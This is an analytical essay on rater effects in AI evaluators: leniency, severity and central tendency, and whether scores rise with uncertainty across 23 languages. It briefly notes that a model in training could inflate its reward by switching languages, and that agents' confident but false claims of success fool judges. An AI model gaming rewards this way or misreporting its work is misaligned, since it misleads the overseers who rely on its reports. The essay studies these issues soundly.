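# Do AI evaluators score more leniently when they are uncertain, and can rater-effect models correct it?

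## How AI evaluators score, and what rater effects are

An AI evaluator is a model that scores a text, most often an answer written by another model or a student. Developers use AI evaluators to compare language models, filter unsafe output and provide the reward signal in training. Educational software increasingly uses them to grade essays. People have mostly validated them by checking how often they agree with humans about which of two answers is better.

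An evaluator can pass that check and still give scores that are all too high or all too low. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that AI evaluators tend to give the same content higher scores in languages with less training data, and that the scores rise with several measures of the evaluator's uncertainty. Exam researchers have studied similar habits in human graders for about a century, and they have statistical models that estimate how harsh each grader is and adjust the marks to compensate. The question is whether their findings explain how AI evaluators score, and whether their models can correct those scores.

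### LLM judges and reward models

An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) prompted to give a score or a verdict. The prompt works like an examiner's marking guide. A typical prompt, used in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), contains a task description, a rubric with one line for each score from 1 to 5, the original instruction, the response to grade and, optionally, a reference answer. The judge must write feedback first and then give a whole-number score.

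Developers can also get a finer score from the same judge. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they can average the permitted scores, weighting each by its probability. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this on a scale from 0 to 9 in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. A judge that gives a 7 a probability of 0.6 and an 8 a probability of 0.4 would return 7.4.

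A *reward model* outputs one number for a response, and it learns to do so from preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its place in a three-step recipe: developers train a language model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on people's preferences, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. The usual training objective for the reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that the better response $y^+$ beats the worse one $y^-$ is

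$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)]}}$$

Training pushes the reward for the preferred response above the reward for the rejected one. There is no rubric, and the rewards have no natural zero, so a reward of 3.5 is meaningful only in comparison with the rewards other responses get.

### Pointwise scores and pairwise choices

An evaluator can give a *pointwise score* to one response on its own, or make a pairwise judgment by choosing between two. LLM judges can do either. Reward models produce pointwise scores, but researchers mostly test how they rank responses. For example, the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) mainly counts how often a reward model scores the correct response highest among four. With two responses, this measure is called *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the better response scores higher.

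Pairwise judging often distinguishes two answers better than pointwise scoring, because pointwise scores tie so easily. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the two methods on 7,000 pairs of responses, with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 gave both responses the same score out of 100 in 3,662 pairs where one was truly better. When asked to choose between the responses in those pairs, it picked one 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy.

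Many uses still need a pointwise score. A school needs to know whether an essay passes, which a ranking of essays can't show. A safety filter blocks whatever falls on the wrong side of a threshold, usually with nothing to compare it to. Liu and colleagues chose pointwise scores for training because comparing answers in pairs takes far more computation.

### How a shift hides from pairwise accuracy

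Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics cure a cold. Response A correctly answers that they do not, since viruses cause colds. Response B recommends a three-day course. An evaluator that scores out of 10 gives A a 6 and B a 4. When the exchange is translated into Hindi, the evaluator gives A an 8 and B a 6, two points more for each. Pairwise accuracy is perfect in both languages, because A beats B both times. But with a pass mark of 5, the bad medical advice fails in English and passes in Hindi.

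The same holds for any pair and any constant. Let $c(x)$ be an amount that depends only on the prompt, which includes the language of the prompt. Then

$$[r(x,y^+)+c(x)]-[r(x,y^-)+c(x)] = r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)$$

and the constant drops out of every comparison between two responses to one prompt. It drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula too, which contains nothing but this difference. *Poolwise* (2026) spells out the consequence: two reward models that differ only by $c(x)$ have the same training loss, the same pairwise accuracy and the same rankings within each prompt. Preference training leaves the shift free to take any value. Training a model to reproduce numerical ratings would penalise it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device". All this explains how a language shift could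 survive both training and testing. It gives no reason for the shift to favour languages with less data.

Zhou and colleagues found shifts of this kind in real evaluators. One of their reward models, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, had a pairwise accuracy of 93% on English safety questions and 87% on the Ukrainian translations. Under a single threshold for all languages it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One item was the loaded question of why free speech leads to hate speech. The model ranked the response that challenged the premise above the one that accepted it in both languages. The worse response scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it. (Accuracy fell by six points as well, so the real shift was not a pure constant.)

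How much a shift in scores harms training depends on how the algorithm uses the scores. Liu and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model being trained writes several answers to each prompt and the judge scores them all. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 4, 6 and 8 produce the same training signal as 6, 8 and 10, so a shift shared by the whole group does not affect training. If the answers within a group are in different languages, however, this calculation does not remove the shift, and an answer in the favoured language gets too much credit. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model could learn to increase its reward by switching languages.

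### Rater effects

Psychologists use the term *rater effects* for patterns in scores that come from the rater instead of the work. The table gives invented scores from four raters for the same five answers on a scale from 0 to 10, next to the scores the answers deserve.

| Answer | Deserved score | Severe rater | Lenient rater | Central rater | Erratic rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
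| B | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 9 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mean | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

*Severity* means tending to score lower than the quality of the work warrants, and *leniency* means tending to score higher. The severe rater takes a point off every answer, and the lenient rater adds one. Both rank the answers correctly, and their scores correlate perfectly with the deserved scores. But if the pass mark is 6, the lenient rater passes C, which should fail, along with D and E.

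*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) also found, in real data, that correlation can miss differences in severity. Twelve LLM judges, including several Claude, Llama and Amazon Nova models, scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, which makes them look nearly interchangeable, but the most severe and most lenient judges were 219 points apart.

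*Central tendency* means that scores bunch too closely around a central value, so weak work scores too high and strong work too low. The central rater in the table halves every answer's distance from 5. The mean and order are still right, but A gains two points and E loses two. This rater would look lenient to anyone who checked it only on weak answers. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reserve the term for bunching at the midpoint of the scale and call bunching anywhere else restriction of range. The distinction matters for LLM judges, whose scores often bunch near the top. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), responses labelled "chosen" in preference data often scored above 8 out of 10, and those labelled "rejected" scored only slightly lower.

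*Random error* has no consistent direction, so the erratic rater's mistakes cancel in the mean. But they put A above B and C above D, and lower the correlation with the deserved scores to 0.72. Averaging many scores from the same rater shrinks random error but does not reduce severity. Sunkavalli saw this when repeated calls to a judge made its scores more stable but no more accurate.

A rater shows *halo* when a general impression of the work influences the scores on separate criteria, as when a fluent essay with a poor argument gets high marks for both language and reasoning. Halo can therefore appear only when work is scored on more than one criterion. In Sunkavalli's test, having an LLM judge score each criterion in a separate call halved the effect.

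A rater can also be lenient with some work and severe with other work. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) lists this as a separate effect called differential rater functioning, and gives as examples raters whose harshness varies with the group of examinees, the criterion or the type of task. Leniency that appears only under uncertainty is a form of this effect. It is harder to establish than a judge's overall severity, because one has to show that scores rise more in the uncertain cases than the quality of the work does.

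For AI evaluators, the rater is one version of a model with one prompt, and an estimate of severity holds only for that combination. Li and colleagues found that listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark and 46% of the smaller Qwen3-8B's. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity shifted in every pair, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000.

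### Lenient compared with what?

The table includes deserved scores, which nobody has in practice, so calling a rater lenient requires choosing a reference. Researchers have never agreed on one. Saal and colleagues found that some researchers defined leniency against a ratee's true level of performance, which no one can observe, and others against the midpoint of the scale, which only makes sense if average work deserves the middle mark. Eckes separates comparisons with other raters from comparisons with an outside criterion.

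Researchers usually check AI evaluators against human scores, which have rater effects of their own. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed the scores that 15 trained people had given to news summaries, most of them written by machines. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.31 to 0.50, on a measure where 1 is perfect. After the analysis adjusted for each rater's severity and central tendency, summaries from two of the models trained on human feedback moved to the top of the ranking, above the human-written ones. An AI evaluator may therefore look lenient only because the few human raters it is compared with are severe.

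The average of a panel of evaluators is easier to get than a human reference. It reveals a judge that differs from the rest, but not an error that all the judges share. If every judge is two points too generous, the average is too. When Sunkavalli replaced the human reference with the panel average, the order of the judges and the 219-point spread stayed the same. Only the zero point moved, and that point determines whether the panel as a whole is lenient.

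A verifiable outcome, such as the correct answer to a sum or a program that passes its tests, is the most reliable reference, but it exists only in some fields and is coarse. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies judges that mark students' mathematical solutions, where the score depends heavily on missing steps and partial credit. A judge that knows only that the final answer is wrong can't tell whether the solution deserves two points or four.

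Zhou and colleagues got their main result by comparing translations of the same content with one another, without using any of these references. This comparison can show that language affects the score, but not which language's score is right. English got the lowest average reward of all 23 languages, which is equally consistent with an evaluator that is too generous in Greek and one that is too strict in English.

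### The claim in four premises

The proposal to explain and correct lenient scoring with the tools of human rating research rests on four premises.

1. AI evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain. Zhou and colleagues proposed this, and their main measure of uncertainty is how surprised a language model is by the text.
2. Findings on human raters explain why. The candidates include leniency, central tendency and the unequal costs of different errors.
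3. A rater-effect model can estimate the shift. The leading one is the many-facet Rasch model, which treats each score as the joint result of the quality of the work, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the rater.
4. Subtracting the estimate corrects the scores. The simplest form is *offset correction*, which takes one constant per rater or per language off every score.

The sections that follow test each premise in turn.

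## Whether AI evaluators are lenient or severe

The evidence is mixed on whether AI evaluators score higher or lower than people overall. This question is separate from the first premise, that scores rise with uncertainty, because a judge that is harsh on average could still be less harsh when it is unsure. But theories of why human raters are lenient can explain AI evaluators' scoring in general only if AI evaluators are lenient overall.

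### Judges that accept failed work

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from judges that must either accept or reject. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 language models, ranging from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to Gemini 2.5 Pro, write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models as a reference. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote of all the judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, which suggests that they tend to miss the same errors. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges called it invalid raised the figure to 30.9%.

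That looks like extreme leniency, but it barely moves the average, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Let $g$ be the share of work that is good, $a$ the share of good work that the judge accepts, and $c$ the share of bad work that it catches. The judge's acceptance rate then differs from the true share of good work by

$$(1-g)(1-c) - g(1-a)$$

The first term is the bad work the judge accepts, and the second is the good work it rejects. A positive result means the judge is lenient overall. With $g = 0.925$, $a = 0.96$ and $c = 0.25$, the judge overstates the share of valid feedback by only two percentage points.

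Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more of the invalid feedback than any other judge (53.5%), but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. By the same formula, it was 11 or 12 points too severe. The largest error any judge made about a single model was also too severe. That judge put the share of valid feedback from Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2%, while the experts put it at 92.8%.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found more leniency in a test with far more failures. They collected 1,019 recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones, such as editing a file or finding something on a website. Three people labelled each recording as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The agents had failed in 57% of the recordings. The judges were 27 vision-language models, which read screenshots as well as text.

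Sun and colleagues sorted the judges' mistakes into six kinds and report that every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task, which made up two-thirds of all mistakes. Wrongful acceptances outnumbered wrongful rejections by three to one across all judges and by about two to one among the strongest judges. A few judges were strict, however. The table applies the formula above to both studies.

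| Study | Judge | Good work accepted | Bad work caught | Net error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Typical judge | 96% | 25% | +2 |
| Jain and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | −11 to −12 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | +30 |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | +2 to +3 |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | −1 |

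Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly rejected about 84 successful runs and wrongly accepted about 74 failed ones, so it was slightly severe overall. The typical judge of student feedback missed a larger share of the bad work than Qwen3-VL-30B did, but its net error was far smaller because there was so little bad work.

The judges seem to accept failed runs because they treat the agent's written account of its reasoning and actions as accurate. When Sun and colleagues removed that account, 22.7% of verdicts changed, compared with only 5–7% when they changed which screenshots the judge saw. A judge can therefore easily accept a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success.

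The judges were more lenient on a harder subset of 284 runs, most of which the human annotators had disagreed about. Qwen3-VL-30B caught 1.5% of the failures there, and even Claude Opus 4.8 caught only 69.7%. Sun and colleagues did not measure how unsure the judges were, and they chose the subset partly to show how easily false claims of success fool judges, so these results cannot establish that the judges were more lenient when uncertain.

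### Graded scores above the human reference

Some judges are also lenient when they give graded scores. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, asked three models 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, such as the slang names for Iraqi banknotes. Native-speaking experts graded the 302 responses. Their rubrics awarded points for required content and deducted points for errors, so a response could score below zero. Five LLM judges then applied the same rubrics, and their average errors, as a percentage of the maximum score, were:

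- GPT-5.4: −1.12
- Grok 4.3: +2.01
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: +3.32
- Claude Opus 4.7: +6.10
- Qwen Plus: +6.56

Four of the five judges were slightly lenient. On individual responses, the judges' scores were an average of 10 to 13 points above or below the expert's, but most of this error cancelled out across responses.

The design probably exaggerates the leniency as well. The experts wrote the deductions after reading each response and listed only errors they had found in it. A judge could confirm or overlook a listed error but could not deduct points for an unlisted one, so its mistakes about deductions could only raise the score. The reference scores are also uncertain, since a single expert graded each response and the Egyptian experts were more lenient than the Iraqi ones.

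The gap is much larger in peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compares ratings of papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Human reviewers gave an average of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and a Llama and a Qwen model each gave 7.9. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) groups manuscripts by quality. Human ratings averaged 3.4 for papers that clearly deserved rejection, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clearly acceptable ones. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, gave all three groups between 7.0 and 7.2 when they read only the text. Their ratings of the acceptable papers were close to the human average, and they were lenient because they did not give the weaker papers lower ratings. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reviews written entirely by language models, where scores for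 soundness, contribution and presentation hardly rose with the quality of the paper.

Not every model reviews this way. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) covers 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The OpenAI and Claude models rated rejected papers and papers accepted as posters much as humans did, but they rated papers selected for talks lower than humans did.

The judging of search results provides a milder example of leniency. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites a comparison over three years of test data in which an LLM judge labelled over 26% more documents "perfectly relevant" than people did.

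### Graded scores below the human reference

Evidence from essay marking suggests severity instead. In Sunkavalli's audit of Brazilian practice essays, eleven of the twelve AI judges scored below the human reference. Ten were between 40 and 189 points below it, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lowest. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 23 points below, too small a gap to pass the threshold that Sunkavalli had set before collecting the data. Only Llama 3.3 70B scored above the human reference, by 30 points, so the spread between the highest and lowest judges was 219 points.

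Sunkavalli also had eleven of the judges score 1,400 English school essays in four sets. Two trained raters had already scored each essay. All eleven judges scored below the raters' average on all four sets. The average shortfall across the sets was 11.6% of the score range for Nova 2 Lite and 31.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two human raters differed from each other by about 1%.

The judges' correlations with the human scores in Portuguese were all between 0.47 and 0.56, and did not show which judges were lenient or severe. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient judge, had a correlation of 0.50, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe, had 0.53. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation, but its scores were 147 points too low.

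The English result is the stronger evidence of severity. The Portuguese scores came from essay-correction websites that did not document who the markers were, so the judges may look severe partly because those markers were generous. The English essays had two independent trained raters whose average scores were nearly the same. The finding applies to judges that scored immediately, because a 100-token limit (roughly 75 words) left them no room to reason first. Rewording the English rubric also changed which judges were harshest, although they still differed widely in severity.

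Newer models also mark university work slightly low. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. On the 608 assignments held back for the final test, each model's average mark was below the official average at every university, by 0.8 to 4.2 points out of 100.

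These averages include errors in both directions. Across the three models combined, assignments with a human mark below 50 got 11.6 points too many, and first-class assignments (70 or above) got 11.9 too few. Sorting work by an imperfect human mark exaggerates this kind of pattern, and in Sunkavalli's English data the pattern held clearly for only two of the four essay sets. But where the pattern is real, the same judge will look lenient when most of the work is weak and severe when most of it is strong.

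### Do stronger models score lower?

The disagreement might arise because the studies tested different models, if better models are less lenient. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that they are. In that study, 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 420 questions and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written them. Models whose own answers scored higher tended to give lower scores ($r = -0.685$).

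Margalit and colleagues treat the correlation as descriptive because it rests on only 12 models, and they warn against concluding that stronger models are intrinsically harsher. A small part of the correlation also comes from excluding each model's score for itself, which meant the best model graded a slightly weaker set of answers than the others did. Because the models were compared only with one another, the correlation can't show whether any of them was too harsh.

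In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found a similar trend in ratings of hate speech. They had 33 models rate social media comments on ten questions, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. More capable models tended to be more reluctant to call comments hateful ($r = 0.52$). But all nine of the models they studied most closely, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were still less reluctant than the median human.

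Hate speech ratings also show that "lenient" can mean either letting things pass or giving high scores. A high score on this scale counts against the comment, so a model that scores high is a strict moderator. Overall, the nine models flagged more comments than people did, which fits a general tendency to give higher scores rather than to let things pass. This did not hold for every question. The models readily applied the general label "hate speech", but were mostly more reluctant than expected to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

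Newer versions of a model aren't reliably harsher than older ones either. In Sunkavalli's audit of five pairs of older and newer models, the newer model was more severe in three pairs and more lenient in two. Claude Sonnet moved 45 points towards leniency between versions 4 and 4.5, then 133 points towards severity in version 4.6.

### What might separate the two groups of results

A few of these studies changed one condition and kept the rest fixed, but each did so within a single kind of task. The comparison between tasks below is therefore inferred from studies that also differ in language, models and reference.

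The form of the score may partly explain why some judges were lenient and others severe, since the accept/reject judges were mostly lenient and the essay judges mostly severe. It can't be the full explanation, because the peer review judges gave graded scores and were more lenient than judges almost anywhere else. Sunkavalli also tested the effect of the rubric directly by asking for one overall score on the Brazilian essays instead of five separate ones. This changed severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations, but the direction varied by judge.

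The need to find hidden errors may better explain why judges are more lenient on some tasks than others. Bad advice on a program, an unfinished computer task and a flawed experiment can all look fine, and a judge that misses the flaw will score too high. By contrast, much of what lowers an essay's mark, such as poor grammar or weak organisation, is visible on the page. The Arabic study also fits this explanation, because its rubric listed the errors to look for and the judges' leniency was small.

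*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares an AI evaluator's scoring of proofs with and without reference material, such as a correct solution. Without this material, the evaluator gave weak proofs (0 to 2 points on a 7-point scale) an average of 1.7 points too many. In 16 of the 20 largest disagreements, the proof was polished but had a fundamental logical error. The reference material also raised the evaluator's scores for strong proofs by 0.8 points, so it did not simply make the evaluator harsher.

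Looking for errors can also make an AI evaluator severe, if it counts errors that experts would not. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares seven AI evaluators with human experts on university-level proofs. The evaluators tended to be lenient in discrete mathematics and severe in continuous analysis. In analysis, they penalised valid proofs for leaving out standard steps, while experts accepted the omissions.

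The human scores used for comparison could also account for part of the difference. The ICLR reviewers gave an average of 4.3, while the British markers averaged between 62 and 68 out of 100 and the three models averaged about 61. A judge that gives most work a middling-to-good score would look lenient beside the ICLR reviewers and slightly severe beside the British markers. Unfamiliarity with local standards can't fully explain the models' low marks, because Corsi and colleagues gave each model the university's usual spread of marks.

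Many LLM judges accept flawed work when they have to find the flaw themselves, but the same kinds of model often mark essays too harshly, so the evidence does not establish a general tendency towards leniency. Nor do these results show whether judges score more leniently when they are uncertain, because none compares a judge's error on each item with how unsure the judge was about it.

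## The evidence that scores rise with uncertainty

The main evidence that scores rise with uncertainty comes from Zhou and colleagues, who compared scores with uncertainty across 23 languages. Their several measures of uncertainty capture quite different things, and some are poor guides to how unsure an evaluator is about a score.

### Measures of uncertainty

*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) measures how improbable a language model finds a text, based on the probability it assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) given everything before it. For a response with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ to an instruction $c$,

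$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} \log P(t_j \mid t_{<j}, c)$$

A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the *summed NLL*, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens, $T$, gives the *per-token NLL*. Many studies instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of per-token NLL.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable a model finds the text, not how uncertain an evaluator is about the score. An answer full of misspellings has a high NLL, but an evaluator could be quite sure that it deserves a low score. Summed NLL also grows with length, so a long, predictable answer can have a higher total than a short, strange one.

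Per-token NLL removes the effect of length but is hard to compare between languages, because language models split text in less familiar languages into more tokens. Suppose a sentence takes 10 tokens in English and 25 in Hebrew, with a summed NLL of 30 in English and 75 in Hebrew. NLL per token is 3 in both languages, although the model assigned the Hebrew sentence a far lower probability. Zhou and colleagues therefore used summed NLL.

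Two other measures come from URM, a reward model that rates five attributes of a response, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and combines the ratings into one reward (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024, *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*). For each attribute, one output (a "head") gives a mean and a standard deviation. *Head disagreement* is the spread of the five means. *Predictive variance* combines the five standard deviations.

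Predictive variance is meant to capture randomness in human preferences, as when people rate the same response differently. Lou and colleagues found that URM ranked responses more accurately when this variance was low, which gives some support for treating high variance as a warning sign. They measured the model's lack of knowledge separately, by training three copies of URM and taking the largest gap between their rewards. *RewardUQ* (2026) also addresses uncertainty from lack of knowledge, describing reward models that give each reward an upper and a lower bound, which are further apart where the training data leave more doubt.

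Measuring uncertainty by the disagreement between heads resembles the three-copies method, but each head scores a different quality. A response that is very helpful and very brief should get different scores from the helpfulness and verbosity heads, however certain the model is of both.

For LLM judges, Zhou and colleagues used *semantic entropy*. They asked the judge for five judgments of the same response, each with written reasoning, and had another model group the judgments that meant the same thing. If $p_k$ is the share of judgments in group $k$, the entropy is

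$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when all five judgments match, 0.67 when they split three to two, and 1.61 when all five differ. This measure is the closest to uncertainty about the verdict. It misses consistent mistakes, because a judge that makes the same error five times has an entropy of zero. It could also be too high in languages where the grouping model separates explanations that mean the same thing.

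Researchers can also calculate entropy from the probabilities a judge assigns to the possible scores, as *TrustJudge* (2025) does. Entropy distinguishes a judge that gives a 4 a probability of 51% from one that gives it 99%, even though both return a 4 if only the most likely score counts. But these probabilities can be overconfident. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a Gemini model that judged images and text put over 99% of its probability on a single score in 83% of cases.

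Repeated ratings of the same response can reveal uncertainty that a single score doesn't show. The 12 judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* rated each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent one. With a panel, disagreement between judges can be mistaken for uncertainty. One formula in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) averages the judges' probabilities that response A is better, then takes the entropy of that average. Two judges that both give 50% get the same result as two that give 99% and 1%, although each judge in the second pair is almost certain.

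### The same content in 23 languages

Zhou and colleagues used RewardBench, a set of English prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, and translations of it into 22 other languages. They took 100 items from each of four categories: chat, safety, reasoning and "Chat-Hard", whose items are designed to trick evaluators. For the main analysis, each evaluator scored only the worse response to each prompt, about 9,200 texts in all.

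The four LLM judges were Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B. Their prompt, translated into the language of the response, asked for a whole number from 1 to 5 but did not define the numbers. The four reward models were URM, BTRM-Qwen-2-7B and two Skywork models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama. Lou and colleagues built URM from Skywork's Llama reward model, so the four reward models aren't independent tests.

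The judges' average scores ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi. Zhou and colleagues describe the shift as 0.4 to 0.5 points, but without Hindi the range is only 0.31. Individual judges sometimes shifted more. Llama 3.1 70B gave the Chat-Hard responses an average of 3.01 in English and 4.15 in Korean. The reward models' average scores, on a standardised scale, were highest in Greek (+0.54) and lowest in English (−0.54).

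These differences were statistically significant for all eight evaluators. But judging by the reported test statistics, language explained only about 0.6% of the variation in Aya's scores and 6.5% in Skywork-LLaMA's, which were the most affected. Even a small effect of language can change many decisions when the threshold is fixed. For each model and category, Zhou and colleagues set one threshold at the median score and compared how many responses passed in each language. Across the four reward models, the gap between the most and least accepted languages averaged 20 points for reasoning and 43 points for Chat-Hard.

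Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of web text, was −0.81. A correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. The correlation was weaker for the LLM judges.

These languages differ in script as well as in the amount of web text available. The five with the highest rewards, Greek, Hebrew, Arabic, Hindi and Ukrainian, all use non-Latin scripts. Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet, tied with Chinese for the second-lowest rewards despite having less data than most of the others. The study also classifies all 23 languages as high- or middle-resource, with Hindi in the high class, so the results provide little evidence about low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

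Two other judges showed the same pattern on safety and Chat-Hard. Average scores varied between languages by 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and by 0.71 to 1.28 points for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on. The correlations with web text were between −0.58 and −0.73. Both models are far behind the leading models of late 2026, although Zhou and colleagues call them frontier judges.

### Is the content really the same, and the ranking equally good?

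The study treats the translations as identical in content. Zhou and colleagues describe them as professional human translations, but Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), who produced them for *M-RewardBench*, report using Google Translate. They had people evaluate the results and removed items that translated badly. They then asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish which response in a pair was better. After corrections, the speakers agreed with the original label 94% to 98% of the time.

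That is good evidence that the better response usually stayed better, but it doesn't establish that each response's quality was unchanged. Machine translation might improve clumsy wording or make an error harder to notice, and either would raise the score for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

Zhou and colleagues also describe pairwise accuracy as uniformly high, varying by 5% or less within each evaluator, but their own table contradicts this. URM's accuracy on chat was 97% in English, 78% in Persian and 56% in Hebrew, which is barely better than chance. Skywork-LLaMA's fell from 99% in English to 74% in Hebrew. Only one of the eight evaluators, BTRM-Qwen, averaged above 90%. The calculation also counted ties as correct, which inflates the accuracy of judges with only five scores to choose from.

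Gureja and colleagues had already found a similar weakness in URM, which was 64% accurate in Hebrew and 80% in Spanish across all their general categories. URM's average score for the worse chat responses was second-highest in Hebrew, the language where it was least able to identify them as worse. Some of the high scores may therefore come from missed flaws rather than lower standards.

### How strongly scores and uncertainty correlate

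Zhou and colleagues calculated the correlations in two ways. One uses the average uncertainty and average score of each language, which gives 23 data points. The other pools individual responses from all languages.

| Evaluator | Measure of uncertainty | Across 23 language averages | Across individual responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reward models together | Summed NLL | +0.81 | +0.50 |
| URM | Head disagreement | +0.73 | +0.92 |
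| URM | Predictive variance | +0.43 | +0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Semantic entropy | +0.68 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Semantic entropy | +0.65 | +0.24 |

All the correlations are positive, but the +0.81 in the first row overstates the link with NLL for most single models, because averaging four models cancels some of their individual quirks. Individually, the models' correlations across languages were +0.67 for BTRM-Qwen, +0.52 for Skywork-LLaMA, +0.51 for Skywork-Gemma and +0.35 for URM, the last of which is not statistically significant. Developers normally use one reward model, so the single-model figures matter more to them.

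Across the 16 combinations of model and task, the mean correlation was +0.38. Nine correlations were significantly positive, and six were too weak to distinguish from zero. The strongest was +0.86, for BTRM-Qwen on Chat-Hard. Skywork-Gemma had a correlation of −0.66 on reasoning, where languages with higher NLL got lower scores.

With only 23 data points, chance could have shifted these correlations considerably. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to +0.67 for URM's +0.35, and from +0.60 to +0.92 for the pooled +0.81. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the languages as unrelated. Fifteen are Indo-European, including five Romance and four Slavic languages. An evaluator that scores Spanish low will probably score Portuguese low too, so the second result adds little information.

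### Why language still predicts scores after controlling for NLL

If NLL fully explained the shift, knowing the language of a response would not help to predict its score once its NLL was known. Zhou and colleagues tested this by fitting three regressions for each reward model and task. The first predicted the score from NLL alone, the second from language alone, and the third from both:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{NLL} + \gamma_\ell + \varepsilon$$

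Here $\gamma_\ell$ is a separate baseline for each language $\ell$, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. If the third regression predicts scores better than the first, language provides information about scores that NLL does not.

It did so in 15 of the 16 combinations, all except URM on safety. The amount that language added varied widely. For Skywork-LLaMA on Chat-Hard, NLL alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, language alone explained 16.5%, and both together explained 20.5%. For BTRM-Qwen on reasoning, NLL alone explained 21.9%, language alone 0.7%, and both together 24.6%.

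Zhou and colleagues conclude that uncertainty does not explain all of the shift. The regressions support a weaker conclusion, partly because they give each language its own baseline. These baselines absorb all the differences between language averages, so the coefficient $\beta_1$ depends only on comparisons between responses in the same language. Language will therefore still predict scores unless the language averages follow the same relationship between uncertainty and score as responses within a language.

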